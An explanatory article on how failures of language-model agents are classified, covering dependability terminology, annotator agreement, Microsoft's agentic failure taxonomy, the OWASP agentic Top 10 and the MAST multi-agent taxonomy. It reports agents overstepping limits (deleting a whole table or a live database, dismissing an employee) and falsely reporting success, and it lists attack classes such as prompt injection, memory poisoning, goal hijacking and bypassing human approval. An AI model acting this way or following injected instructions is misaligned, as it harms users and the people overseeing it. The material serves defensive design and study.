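# Taxonomies of failure modes in language-model agents

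## How agent failures are recorded and classified

A taxonomy of failure modes names and defines the recurring ways in which a kind of system goes wrong. Researchers and companies have proposed many taxonomies for agents since 2025. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. It may search a company's files, write and run code, or book travel. People need to identify the kind of failure before they can choose a sensible repair, but the published taxonomies often classify the same failure differently.

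### One run and its trace

Suppose that a user asks an agent to add up a caterer's invoices for March and to email the total, in euros, to the accounts department. The run might go like this:

1. The model writes a plan: find the invoices, add the amounts, send the email.
2. It calls a file-search tool with the words "caterer invoice March", and the tool returns three file names.
3. It calls a file-reading tool, which returns the amounts: 400 euros, 250 euros and 300 US dollars.
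4. It calls a calculator with 400 + 250 + 300 and gets back 950.
5. It calls the email tool but puts the address in a field named "recipient" where the tool expects "to". The tool rejects the call with an error message.
6. It repeats the call with the right field name. The email goes out, giving the total as 950 euros, and the model ends the run with a message that the task is complete.

A language model only produces text. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The software around the model, called the scaffold, detects the call, runs the tool and gives the model the result for its next step. The scaffold also supplies the instructions, the list of tools and any memory, and it decides when the run ends. OpenAI's developer guide *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* calls this layer the "harness".

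The trace is the step-by-step record of one run's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. Some papers call it a trajectory or a transcript. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. In the invoice run, too, the agent reports success in its last message, but the accounts department has a wrong figure.

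Several descriptions of this failure are correct at once. The symptom, which is what an observer sees go wrong, is a wrong total. The root cause, the earlier fault whose removal would have prevented the symptom, is most plausibly adding dollars to euros. That addition is also a good candidate for the critical step, the step from which the run does not recover. An annotator might equally record a specification error (a failure in what the agent was told to do, or in how well it followed those instructions), because the user asked for euros, or a verification error, because the agent stopped without checking its work. The rejected email call is an execution error, a failure in carrying out a step, and it did no lasting harm. If one agent had read the invoices and passed the three numbers to a second agent without their currencies, the same wrong total would have come from a coordination error,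 a failure in the exchange of information or the division of work.

How researchers define an agent influences which failures they look for. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its prompt, its conversation so far and its ability to act on an environment. The paper studies multi-agent systems, in which several agents, usually with different roles, exchange messages to complete one task. Its definition draws attention to instructions and conversations. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which, at each step, the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from memory, reasons, plans, acts through a tool and updates its memory. Researchers who start from this loop will tend to look for the part that failed.

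### Fault, error and failure

Software engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) name three older classifications as foundations that are still useful for agents.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the invoice run, the failure is the email, and the error is the figure of 950, which remained in the run's state from the addition until the email was sent. The fault is harder to name because, as "adjudged or hypothesized" implies, someone has to judge what caused the error. It could be a weakness of the model, a scaffold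 without an exchange-rate tool, or an instruction that never mentions foreign currencies.

Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures, since a system may overwrite or correct a bad state before it reaches the user. The rejected email call is one such error. They also describe a chain in which one component's failure becomes a fault for the component that depends on it. If an agent omits the currencies, an annotator who draws the system boundary around that agent would classify the omission as a failure, while one who draws it around the agent that does the adding would classify it as an external fault. Annotators can therefore disagree about the cause even when they have all read the trace correctly.

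Their definition also measures failure against the system's intended purpose rather than its written specification. An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still fail if the instructions were bad. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that failures can be "subjective and disputable". This problem comes up often with agents because the specification may be only a sentence or two of ordinary language.

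IEEE's *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies* (2010) uses the same terms as Avižienis and colleagues but places error before fault. An error is a human action that produces an incorrect result, a fault is the manifestation of that error in the software, and a failure may occur when the software encounters the fault. Taken literally, this definition of error excludes errors made by the model itself. Two of the standard's requirements are more useful for agents. An organisation that classifies anomalies must state the reference standard it uses to decide what counts as a failure, and how it resolves disagreements over classification. IEEE made the standard inactive in March 2020, as it does with standards that go ten years without revision.

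In the third forerunner, *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) at IBM wanted labels that programmers could apply quickly and with little confusion. They kept the classes few and mutually exclusive, and they separated two attributes. The defect type records the meaning of the fix, such as "assignment" for a few lines that set a wrong value or "function" for a defect that needs a formal design change. The trigger records the condition that let the defect surface, such as a heavy workload. The set of types grew from five to eight as pilot projects found defects that the first five did not describe well.

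Classifying defects can change what engineers do about them. In MVS, an IBM operating system, classification attributed 12.4% of a class of memory-corruption defects to timing and a much larger share to boundary conditions. Engineers had commonly believed that timing was the main trigger, which would have justified tests on many hardware configurations. The results suggested that inspecting the code would find more of these defects for the same or less money.

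Chillarege and colleagues distrusted labels such as "where injected", for which a programmer must say at what stage a defect entered the product. They called such schemes good opinion surveys that do not measure the process. Their own defect type avoids this problem because the programmer chooses it when making the correction. This feature transfers least well to agents, because somebody who labels a trace usually has no repair to go by. A statement that the model "planned badly" at step 1 is therefore closer to "where injected" than to their defect type.

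### Two ways to build a taxonomy

In the top-down approach, experts start from a description of the system or a list of threats and work out what could go wrong. Avižienis and colleagues classified faults this way, using eight two-way distinctions, such as malicious or non-malicious and internal or external. These distinctions give 2⁸ = 256 combinations in theory, of which they identified 31 as likely. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering, analysts also examine a system part by part before anything has broken. A top-down list can include attacks and accidents that nobody has yet seen, but it doesn't show how often each one happens, and some of its categories may never be used.

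Bottom-up classification starts from traces. It usually uses grounded theory, a qualitative research method in which researchers start without a hypothesis and derive categories from the material. Annotators begin with open coding, writing free-form descriptions of whatever looks wrong. One might write "added dollars to euros" for an invoice run, and another might write "mixed kilograms and pounds" for a different run. The annotators then repeatedly compare descriptions across traces and systems and merge similar ones, so these two might become "ignores units". They stop at saturation, when further traces yield no new labels.

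Cemri and colleagues followed this procedure for MAST, their taxonomy of multi-agent failures. Six experts examined 150 traces from five multi-agent frameworks on programming and mathematics tasks, each spending more than 20 hours on annotation. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines. If the experts had divided them evenly, 20 hours each would have allowed about 48 minutes per trace, so they probably read selectively in places. Three annotators then labelled five traces at a time with the draft categories, discussed every disagreement, and redefined, added, merged or removed categories before the next round. After three rounds they had a codebook of written definitions and boundary rules for assigning labels.

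Saturation does not guarantee that a set of labels is complete. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, found four distinct approaches to the concept and inconsistent use of it. Under any approach, saturation applies only to the traces that the annotators chose. Programming and mathematics traces may stop yielding new labels before anyone has examined an agent that handles invoices. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their list covers every failure.

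Li and colleagues built their taxonomy from two sets of failure records and wrote down their rules for changing labels. They first open-coded 397 failure records from the research literature and merged labels that referred to the same mechanism. They split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, diagnostic signal or remedy, so two failures with identical symptoms could get different labels. They kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis or engineering. They then tested the draft on 1,196 failures from GitHub, adding a new type only when several records showed the same mechanism and no existing type covered it. After each change they rechecked the records they had already coded, and they froze the taxonomy when a recheck found no more recurring mechanisms that lacked a label.

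### What gets a label

A list of categories leaves several choices open, and two teams can use the same list and still produce figures that do not compare.

Annotators can label a whole run, a single step or a fault episode, which Li and colleagues define as a fragment of evidence about one occurrence of one fault. The invoice run counts as one failed run but contains at least two faulty steps, the addition and the malformed email call. The choice of unit can therefore change totals greatly. The GitHub episodes that Li and colleagues coded came from 467 problem reports and proposed code changes, 301 of which yielded more than one episode.

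Studies also differ in how many labels they assign to each failed run. Cemri and colleagues let a trace carry several failure modes. Li and colleagues give each episode one failure type, one primary workflow stage and one primary agent capability, while allowing that other stages or capabilities may have contributed. Using a single label makes percentages easy to interpret but forces the annotator to choose when several labels fit. Using several labels records more of what went wrong, but readers then have to check whether "12%" means 12% of traces or 12% of all labels.

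Researchers also have to choose whether to examine only failed runs or all runs. Failed runs are the main interest, and reading only those saves a lot of time, but it leaves no successful runs for comparison. Suppose malformed tool calls appear in 30 of 100 failed runs and also in 30 of 100 successful runs, where the agent simply tried again. Someone who read only the failed runs would think the malformed calls were a serious problem.

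Annotators must choose whether to label a failure by its symptom or its cause. Li and colleagues give the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have invented a wrong argument, the request may have been valid but the outside service down, or the service may have returned garbled data that the agent failed to check. "Tool failure" describes all three, but each needs a different fix. Their rule is to label the point where the defect entered, if the evidence shows it, and otherwise the first point where it became visible. This rule is practical, but it can mix causes and symptoms in the same column of results, depending on how good the evidence was.

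The source of the records affects how common each type of failure appears to be. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, failures of external tools and services make up 26.3% of the GitHub episodes but 2.8% of the records from the literature, while planning failures make up 0.7% of the GitHub episodes and 8.1% of the literature records. Because programmers report the failures they encounter and researchers write about those that interest them, Li and colleagues treat the gap as a difference in what each source captures and draw no conclusion about how often such failures happen in use.

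### Measuring agreement between annotators

If two people apply the same codebook to the same traces and come up with different labels, the counts mean little. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

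Take 100 traces and one question, whether the agent finished without checking its work.

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: yes | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Annotator A: no | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

The two annotators both say yes on 40 of the 100 traces and both say no on 45, so their observed agreement is p_o = 0.85. Annotator A says yes 48% of the time and B 47%. If they labeled independently at those rates, they would both say yes on 0.48 × 0.47 ≈ 0.23 of the traces and both say no on 0.52 × 0.53 ≈ 0.28, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e ≈ 0.50. This gives κ ≈ (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, meaning their agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect.

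Raw agreement can make a classification scheme look much more reliable than it is. Cemri and colleagues tested an LLM annotator, a language model prompted with a codebook to label traces in place of a person. Without worked examples in its prompt, it matched the human labels 89% of the time, but κ was only 0.58. These figures imply, by the formula for κ, a chance agreement of about 0.74. Chance agreement is likely to be this high when most failure modes are absent from most traces, which also makes κ harder to interpret for rare labels.

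Annotators use κ both while building a scheme and afterwards. Li and colleagues measured a κ of about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot, attributed much of the disagreement to unclear boundaries between categories, and rewrote the codebook. When a second person later labelled 150 GitHub episodes independently, κ for the failure type was 0.65. A higher κ means that people can apply the definitions more consistently, but their labels can still be wrong, because two annotators with the same codebook can make the same mistake about what caused a failure.

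### The main approaches

Published schemes classify failures by different criteria. Industry taxonomies tend to start from risks and attacks. MAST assigns each failure to a stage of multi-agent work. Other schemes classify failures by which module of the agent failed (memory, reflection, planning or action), which check a tool call failed, or how far a coding agent had got in its task. Some borrow their categories from the study of human error and from safety engineering. Taxonomy designers disagree about whether a label should name the symptom or the root cause, and whether one fixed list can serve every agent or each system needs its own. How much annotators agree, and whether two schemes give the same failure comparable labels, are empirical questions.

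## Industry taxonomies of agent risks and attacks

Security teams write industry taxonomies mainly for the planning stage, before an agent has produced any traces to classify. They work largely top-down, listing the attacks and harms that an agent could permit. A company that plans to give an agent access to its payroll, for example, has to decide which records the agent may read, which actions need a person's approval and what to log. These decisions are hard to reverse once the system is running.

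Designers who waited for traces would also miss rare failures. If a disastrous failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 150 traces, the number MAST is based on, has about a 1.5% chance of containing it. A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't reveal attacks, because nobody in a set of programming and mathematics tasks is trying to make the agent misbehave. A failure that exposes the payroll belongs on the designer's list even if its frequency is unknown.

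### Adversarial and unprovoked failures

Microsoft's first taxonomy of this type, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), predates language-model agents. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, for example by poisoning its training data. It also lists six unintentional failures, such as a robot knocking over a vase because its reward depends only on moving a box. It defines unintentional failures as outcomes that are "formally correct but completely unsafe", which fits the robot but not an agent that gets an invoice total wrong, since that output isn't formally correct.

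A definition based on the trigger works better for agents. Under this definition, a failure is adversarial if someone deliberately supplied the input or component that set it off, and unprovoked otherwise. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed events, uses the class "safety failure" for events in which no adversary supplied the trigger.

The same weakness can produce both unprovoked and adversarial failures. For example, an agent summarising an email that contains the sentence "forward this to the whole department" might forward the email. The failure is unprovoked if a colleague wrote the sentence for human readers and adversarial if an outsider wrote it for the agent, but the two traces could be identical. A developer can estimate the rate of unprovoked failures by running the agent on ordinary work, whereas the rate of adversarial failures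 depends on how many people attack the agent and how hard they try.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of April 2025

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. In April 2025, Bryan, Severi and colleagues on the team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. They interviewed outside practitioners who build agents and worked with research, security and product groups across Microsoft. They also tried to make existing systems fail, reviewed code and threat models (structured accounts of possible attacks on a system and the defenses against them), and considered designs that researchers were still developing. They describe this work as a failure mode and effects analysis. They do not report how many people they interviewed or systems they tested.

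The taxonomy sorts 27 categories of failure into two divisions, security (16 categories) and safety (11). Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people see data), integrity (the system is improperly altered) or availability (the system stops working for its users). Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and typically harm users or society. Each division separates "novel" failures, which occur only in agents, from "existing" ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

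| Security category | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | Novel | An attacker gives an existing agent new instructions or a model that breaks its safeguards |
| Agent injection | Novel | An attacker adds a malicious agent to a multi-agent system |
| Agent impersonation | Novel | A malicious agent poses as one that the other agents accept |
| Agent provisioning poisoning | Novel | An attacker tampers with the process that creates new agents |
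| Agent flow manipulation | Novel | An attacker redirects, reorders or ends the sequence of agents' work |
| Multi-agent jailbreaks | Novel | Exchanges between agents produce text that defeats the safeguards and escapes detection |
| Memory poisoning and theft | Existing | An attacker plants content in memory that changes the agent's later actions |
| Targeted knowledge base poisoning | Existing | An attacker corrupts the reference material that an agent consults for its role |
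| Cross-domain prompt injection | Existing | The agent treats instructions in outside data as instructions to itself |
| Human-in-the-loop bypass | Existing | An attacker evades an approval step or gets a person to approve a malicious action |
| Function compromise and malicious functions | Existing | An attacker takes control of a tool that the agent uses |
| Incorrect permissions | Existing | The agent has access that its user lacks, and an attacker exploits the gap |
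| Resource exhaustion | Existing | An attacker makes the agent use up resources that others need |
| Insufficient isolation | Existing | The agent's actions reach systems or people outside its intended scope |
| Excessive agency | Existing | Poorly limited instructions let the agent take decisions that nobody expected |
| Loss of data provenance | Existing | Data loses the record of its origin as it passes between agents |

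None of the 11 safety categories needs an attacker.

| Safety category | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-agent responsible-AI issues | Novel | Harmful material in messages between agents reaches a user |
| Harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios | Novel | The agent favours some users when it balances competing requests |
| Organizational knowledge loss | Novel | An organisation loses skills or relationships because agents do the work |
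| Prioritization leading to user safety issues | Novel | The agent puts its objective ahead of the safety of people or other systems |
| Insufficient transparency and accountability | Existing | The logs do not show how the agent reached a decision |
| User impersonation | Existing | The agent poses as a human without disclosing that it is an AI |
| Parasocial relationships | Existing | A user forms an attachment to the agent that harms the user |
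| Bias amplification | Existing | The agent absorbs bias from a user or another agent and reinforces it |
| Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | Existing | The agent asks for approval without giving enough information |
| Hallucinations | Existing | The agent presents incorrect information as fact |
| Misinterpretation of instructions | Existing | The agent misunderstands what the user wants and acts on the mistake |

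Bryan and colleagues in principle classify failures as safety or security by their consequences, but some of their examples don't fit. They illustrate misinterpretation with a user who says "get rid of it" about one database record, and the agent deletes the whole table. That is a loss of availability, and so a security failure by their definition, but they classify it under safety. In their example of excessive agency, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. The harm to a person would make this a safety failure, but they classify it under security. The presence of an attacker predicts the classification better than the stated criteria do, since the definitions of 13 of the 16 security failures involve an attacker or a malicious component.

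Bryan and colleagues list eight effects separately from the failure modes, including denial of service, knowledge loss and "agent misalignment", in which the agent pursues a purpose that neither its user nor its creator wanted. All six novel security modes have the same six effects, so someone who sees only the effect cannot tell which of these modes caused it. This matters little to a designer, who has to guard against every mode in advance, but it is a serious limitation for someone who has to explain a failed run.

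The invoice run from the previous section fits the taxonomy poorly. Its wrong total could count as a hallucination or as a misinterpretation of the request for euros, and the malformed email call has no category. This is because Bryan and colleagues deliberately left out failures that agents inherit from the underlying models unless the agent setting adds something new. They also state that their list is not exhaustive.

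Microsoft recommended that engineers use the taxonomy while designing an agent and that security staff use it to decide what to probe before launch.

### Version 2.0 and a year of red teaming

In 2026 Microsoft released version 2.0, which it described in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. Four developments prompted the revision:

- Open-source agent frameworks spread quickly. OpenClaw, launched in January 2026, gathered over 336,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an audit shortly after its launch found 512 vulnerabilities.
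- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual standard for connecting models to external tools. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025.
- Computer-use agents, which operate a graphical interface as a person would, moved from research into products.
- The red team completed twelve months of tests on deployed agents. Version 1 had been largely a forecast.

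Microsoft added seven categories, including goal hijacking, which separates an attacker's objective from the means of attack. Agent compromise gives the attacker control of the agent's instructions or model, while goal hijacking uses instructions that look like part of the task to redirect the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent. A check that the agent's own prompt and model are intact could therefore miss goal hijacking.

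Inter-agent trust escalation occurs when a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it doesn't have, and the agent distributing the work fails to verify the claim. This differs from agent impersonation in version 1, which required a new agent to pose as an existing one. Session context contamination resembles memory poisoning but happens within a single session. Material that an adversary introduces early biases later steps, and no single step is suspicious enough to trigger a control.

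Two additions concern outside components. Agentic supply chain compromise differs from older supply-chain attacks because the component carries instructions in ordinary language and need not contain malicious code. MCP and plugin abuse separates attacks that depend on those protocols from the older, broader category of function compromise. The boundary between the two is unclear because a third-party tool with a poisoned description appears to fit both.

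A visual attack on a computer-use agent places instructions for the agent in screen content that looks harmless to a person. Microsoft sees no meaningful precedent for this in version 1, although the old definition of cross-domain prompt injection covered instructions in any data source. The new category is probably still useful, because a tester who thinks only of documents and emails might never examine the screen. The last addition, capability or architecture disclosure, occurs when an agent reveals details such as its tools, prompt structure or approval rules. These details help an attacker plan, which makes such leaks more serious in an agent than in a chatbot, where they are mostly embarrassing.

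A year of testing supported some of the forecast. Bryan and colleagues had called cross-domain prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, and the red team found it the most reliable way to gain entry. Memory poisoning was also frequent, often in combination with cross-domain prompt injection. The red team exploited human-in-the-loop bypass most consistently. Version 1 had listed all three as "existing" categories.

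Microsoft writes that its findings falsified other predictions, but in its announcement it does not name those predictions or give frequencies for the six novel security modes. Readers therefore cannot tell whether agent provisioning poisoning, for example, was rare, was impossible in the tested systems, or was never attempted.

Where Microsoft reports frequencies, it uses words rather than numbers, rating the bypass of human approval "very high" and prompt injection and memory poisoning "high". Without the number of engagements, attempts and successes, nobody can compare these ratings with another team's results or with next year's. Even exact counts would measure how often skilled testers succeed with the methods they choose, not how often failures occur in ordinary use.

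### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community best known for its lists of software security risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes the entries as the "most critical security risks" facing agents, so each entry is a risk, and the list does not try to cover every way an agent can fail. The table pairs each entry, as Sotiropoulos (2026) explains it in *Agentic Security*, with the closest items in Microsoft's taxonomy. The pairings are approximate and based on comparing the definitions.

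| OWASP entry | Meaning | Closest Microsoft items |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Attackers change an agent's goals through natural-language input | Goal hijacking; cross-domain prompt injection |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | Agent action abuse (an effect) |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | An agent gains authority it should not have | Incorrect permissions; inter-agent trust escalation |
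| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside tools, prompts or agents bring in malicious behaviour | Supply chain compromise; MCP and plugin abuse |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | An agent generates or runs unsafe code | Insufficient isolation |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False content in memory or context affects later behaviour | Memory poisoning; session context contamination |
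| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | Agent impersonation; agent flow manipulation |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault or malicious event spreads through linked agents | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | Attackers exploit a user's excessive trust in the agent | Human-in-the-loop bypass |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Agent compromise; agent misalignment (an effect) |

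Microsoft's and OWASP's lists overlap heavily on security. Two of Microsoft's later additions, goal hijacking and supply chain compromise, have nearly the same names as entries OWASP had already published. Microsoft's concerns about bias, lost skills and emotional attachment have no counterpart in OWASP's list because it covers security risks. The lists also differ in how they classify harmful use of a legitimate tool, which OWASP lists as an entry and Microsoft treats as an effect of whichever attack caused it.

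This convergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups worked closely together, and experts who read each other's drafts can be expected to arrive at similar lists. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists two leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team among its expert reviewers, including Bryan, who led the work on Microsoft's taxonomy. It also notes that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's earlier document on agent threats.

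According to OWASP, more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, which Sotiropoulos describes as a combination of real incidents and expert views. That is a sensible basis for choosing ten risks. Although the risks are numbered as if ranked, neither OWASP's announcement nor the account by Sotiropoulos and colleagues gives a count or severity score for any of them, so the order doesn't establish that the third is worse or more common than the seventh.

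Most of the ten assume an attacker, though two also cover failures that occur without one. Sotiropoulos's example of a cascading failure is a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, after which other agents shut down parts of the network. His example of a rogue agent is a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, although nobody had attacked it. Under Microsoft's taxonomy, this could be excessive agency, or a harmful choice of priorities if the agent was pursuing some objective of its task. The label "rogue agent" describes how alarming the behaviour was, but an engineer can learn little from it about what to repair.

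### Do the categories work on real incidents?

Kumar and colleagues assigned OWASP's categories to the 487 records in their registry. They judged 36 to be outside the list's scope and found at least one category for each of the remaining 451. This shows that the list is broad, but not that it distinguishes one failure from another, since a single catch-all category would also cover every record. They decline to use the resulting counts as estimates of how common each risk is, because the categories overlap, a record can have several categories, and some categories were assigned by rule.

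Their registry also indicates how much a list of attacks can leave out. Of the 184 records in which a real party suffered harm, 87 (47%) were safety failures with no adversary. The records come from public disclosures and include some physical systems as well as language-model agents, so this figure is not a rate for deployed agents. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with treating failures without an adversary as a minor supplement to security. Tests that start from attacks have the same gap. In all 1,054 cases of the InjecAgent benchmark, outside data carries malicious instructions. The benchmark covers three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces, which are the parts of a system through which a failure can enter.

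Other records in the registry support the attack-centred approach. Of these, 285 are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, and only five of those involved actual harm. The other 280 describe weaknesses with no documented harm, which a forward-looking taxonomy is meant to capture. A taxonomy built only from harmful incidents would have excluded them.

There seems to be no published study of how consistently people apply Microsoft's or OWASP's categories. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check every record, but that reviewer could see the existing labels, so they report no agreement statistic. The closest evidence comes from a different classification of attacks, in the literature review *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Two coders reached a κ of 0.75 on the main class of attack, but only 0.37 on where a safeguard should apply. Even the higher figure covers only the attacks that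 both coders had identified, which were 164 of the 367 they found between them. They therefore disagreed more about what counted as a separate attack than about how to classify it. People can apparently classify attacks consistently once they agree on what the attacks are, but this isn't direct evidence about the two industry lists.

Microsoft calls version 2.0 "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", and would answer that such complaints judge the taxonomy by a purpose it was not built for. A design team takes each category in turn and considers whether the failure could occur in its system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. For this purpose, overlapping categories do much less harm than missing ones. If one engineer files a poisoned tool description under supply chain and another files it under plugin abuse, both can still decide to verify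 the tool before installing it.

This is a good reply where design is concerned, and it accounts for most of the overlap and the lack of agreement figures. It doesn't justify leaving out ordinary mistakes, because a designer also needs to plan for errors such as an agent adding dollars to euros. It also doesn't cover Microsoft's statements about which failures its testers met most often, because those are measurements and need counts.

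A threat-modelling tool should also be tested on whether teams that use it find more weaknesses, or build safer systems, than teams that don't. Evidence on this is limited. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its development process across the whole organisation after adopting the 2019 taxonomy, and that its data scientists and security engineers could then model threats more effectively. They don't compare these results with those of teams that worked without the taxonomy.

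## MAST and the classification of multi-agent failures

Dividing a task among several agents often brings only a small gain, though developers hope that each agent will do a narrower job well and that the agents will catch one another's mistakes. *ToMAS* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for how well agents track what other agents know, cites a simple pipeline without agents that nearly matched the best open-source results on a set of software repairs, at lower cost. It also cites evidence that drawing several answers from one model and keeping the best frequently matches a multi-agent design on the same budget.

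Cemri and colleagues attribute many failures to how a system of agents is organised rather than to weak models. Organisation here covers four things: which roles exist, what instructions each agent gets, who passes information to whom, and who checks the result. On this view, capable agents can fail together, as capable people can in a badly run office. A developer who accepts this view will redesign the system instead of waiting for a better model.

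### From 150 traces to 1,642

The six experts derived MAST by reading 150 traces from five systems: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld and AG2. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, with agents that play roles such as programmer and tester. AG2 is a general toolkit for conversations between agents, and Cemri and colleagues ran it on mathematics problems.

Once the annotators agreed closely on the definitions (κ = 0.88), Cemri and colleagues applied them to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including two newly added general-purpose systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus. An LLM annotator assigned most of the labels because reading every trace at the experts' original pace would have taken more than 1,300 hours. The resulting dataset, MAST-Data, covers programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks, with models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families.

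### The fourteen modes

MAST's three categories roughly follow the course of a run, from set-up through the agents' exchanges to the final check. The table shortens Cemri and colleagues' definitions and adds each mode's share in MAST-Data.

| Category | Mode | Share | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobey task specification | 11.8% | The agents break a requirement or constraint of the task |
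| | Disobey role specification | 1.5% | An agent steps outside its assigned role and may behave like another agent |
| | Step repetition | 15.7% | The agents needlessly redo steps they have completed |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | Recent messages drop out of the context, and an agent returns to an earlier state of the conversation |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | The agents do not recognise the conditions that should end the run |
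| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | 2.2% | A conversation starts over without good reason and may lose its progress |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information without asking for more |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% | The agents drift away from the task's objective |
| | Information withholding | 0.85% | An agent does not share information that would affect another agent's decisions |
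| | Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | An agent disregards what another agent has told it or recommended |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | An agent's action does not match its own stated reasoning |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | 6.2% | The run ends before the agents have exchanged what they need or met the objective |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | The agents skip all or part of the check on their results |
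| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The agents check a result but fail to validate it properly |

One run can show several of these failures. In the two-agent version of the invoice run, the first agent withholds information when it passes on three amounts without their currencies. The second fails to ask for clarification, and if neither checks the total, the run also lacks verification. Verification can also fail because the checks are too shallow. In one ChatDev run, the agents accepted a chess program that compiled but that they had not tested against the rules of chess.

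The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of all labels assigned, not of runs. Four modes (step repetition, reasoning-action mismatch, unawareness of termination conditions and disobeying the task) make up 53% of the labels, and a single agent could commit any of them. The two modes that most clearly need a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, make up less than 3%. About two-fifths of the "inter-agent misalignment" labels are for agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning. The category totals therefore make teamwork look like a bigger source of failure than the individual modes do.

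The shares also come mostly from machine labels on runs of GPT-4o-era models, so a developer in late 2026 can't treat them as current rates. Later papers nonetheless apply them to other systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) proposes a design for agents that investigate the causes of problems, and claims that this design eliminates system design issues and verification failures, which together "account for over two-thirds of observed failures". That figure is the sum of MAST's 44.2% and 23.5%, so it describes different tasks and models from the paper's own.

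### Three versions

Each category's share of failures differs between versions of the paper. Gradient Flow's *Why Your Multi-Agent AI Keeps Failing* describes the first version, in which the taxonomy was still called MASFT and each category held nearly a third of the failures. The shares were 42%, 37% and 21% in the second version and 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% in the published version. Because the set of traces grew between versions, these changes don't show that any kind of failure became more or less common.

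The first category's name also changed, from "specification and system design" to "specification issues" and then to "system design issues". The second name suggests that someone wrote poor instructions, and the third suggests that the designer was at fault more broadly. Neither name fits an agent that disobeyed a clear instruction, which is often what happens in traces labeled "disobey task specification".

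Readers who see a MAST figure cited elsewhere need to know which version it came from. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute 79% of the failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the base model, the language model on which the agents run. The number matches the sum of the first two categories in the second version, 42% and 37%; in the published version they total about 77%. A larger problem is that the MAST labels don't support the comparison with base models, because annotators recorded what went wrong in each run but not whether a better model would have avoided it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also give failure rates of 41% to 87% "in production", although Cemri and colleagues measured those rates on benchmarks.

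### Are the categories distinct?

Cemri and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 to 0.32 between MAST's three failure categories across traces. Squaring the highest gives about 0.10, so the presence of one category accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in another. These weak correlations support separating the categories, which would have little point if all three always appeared in the same runs.

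Individual modes overlap more, with correlations of up to 0.63, which corresponds to about 40% shared variation. A rare mode can be closely connected to another mode even when their correlation is low. For example, if one mode occurs in 2% of traces, another occurs in 30%, and the rare one never appears without the common one, their correlation is only about 0.22.

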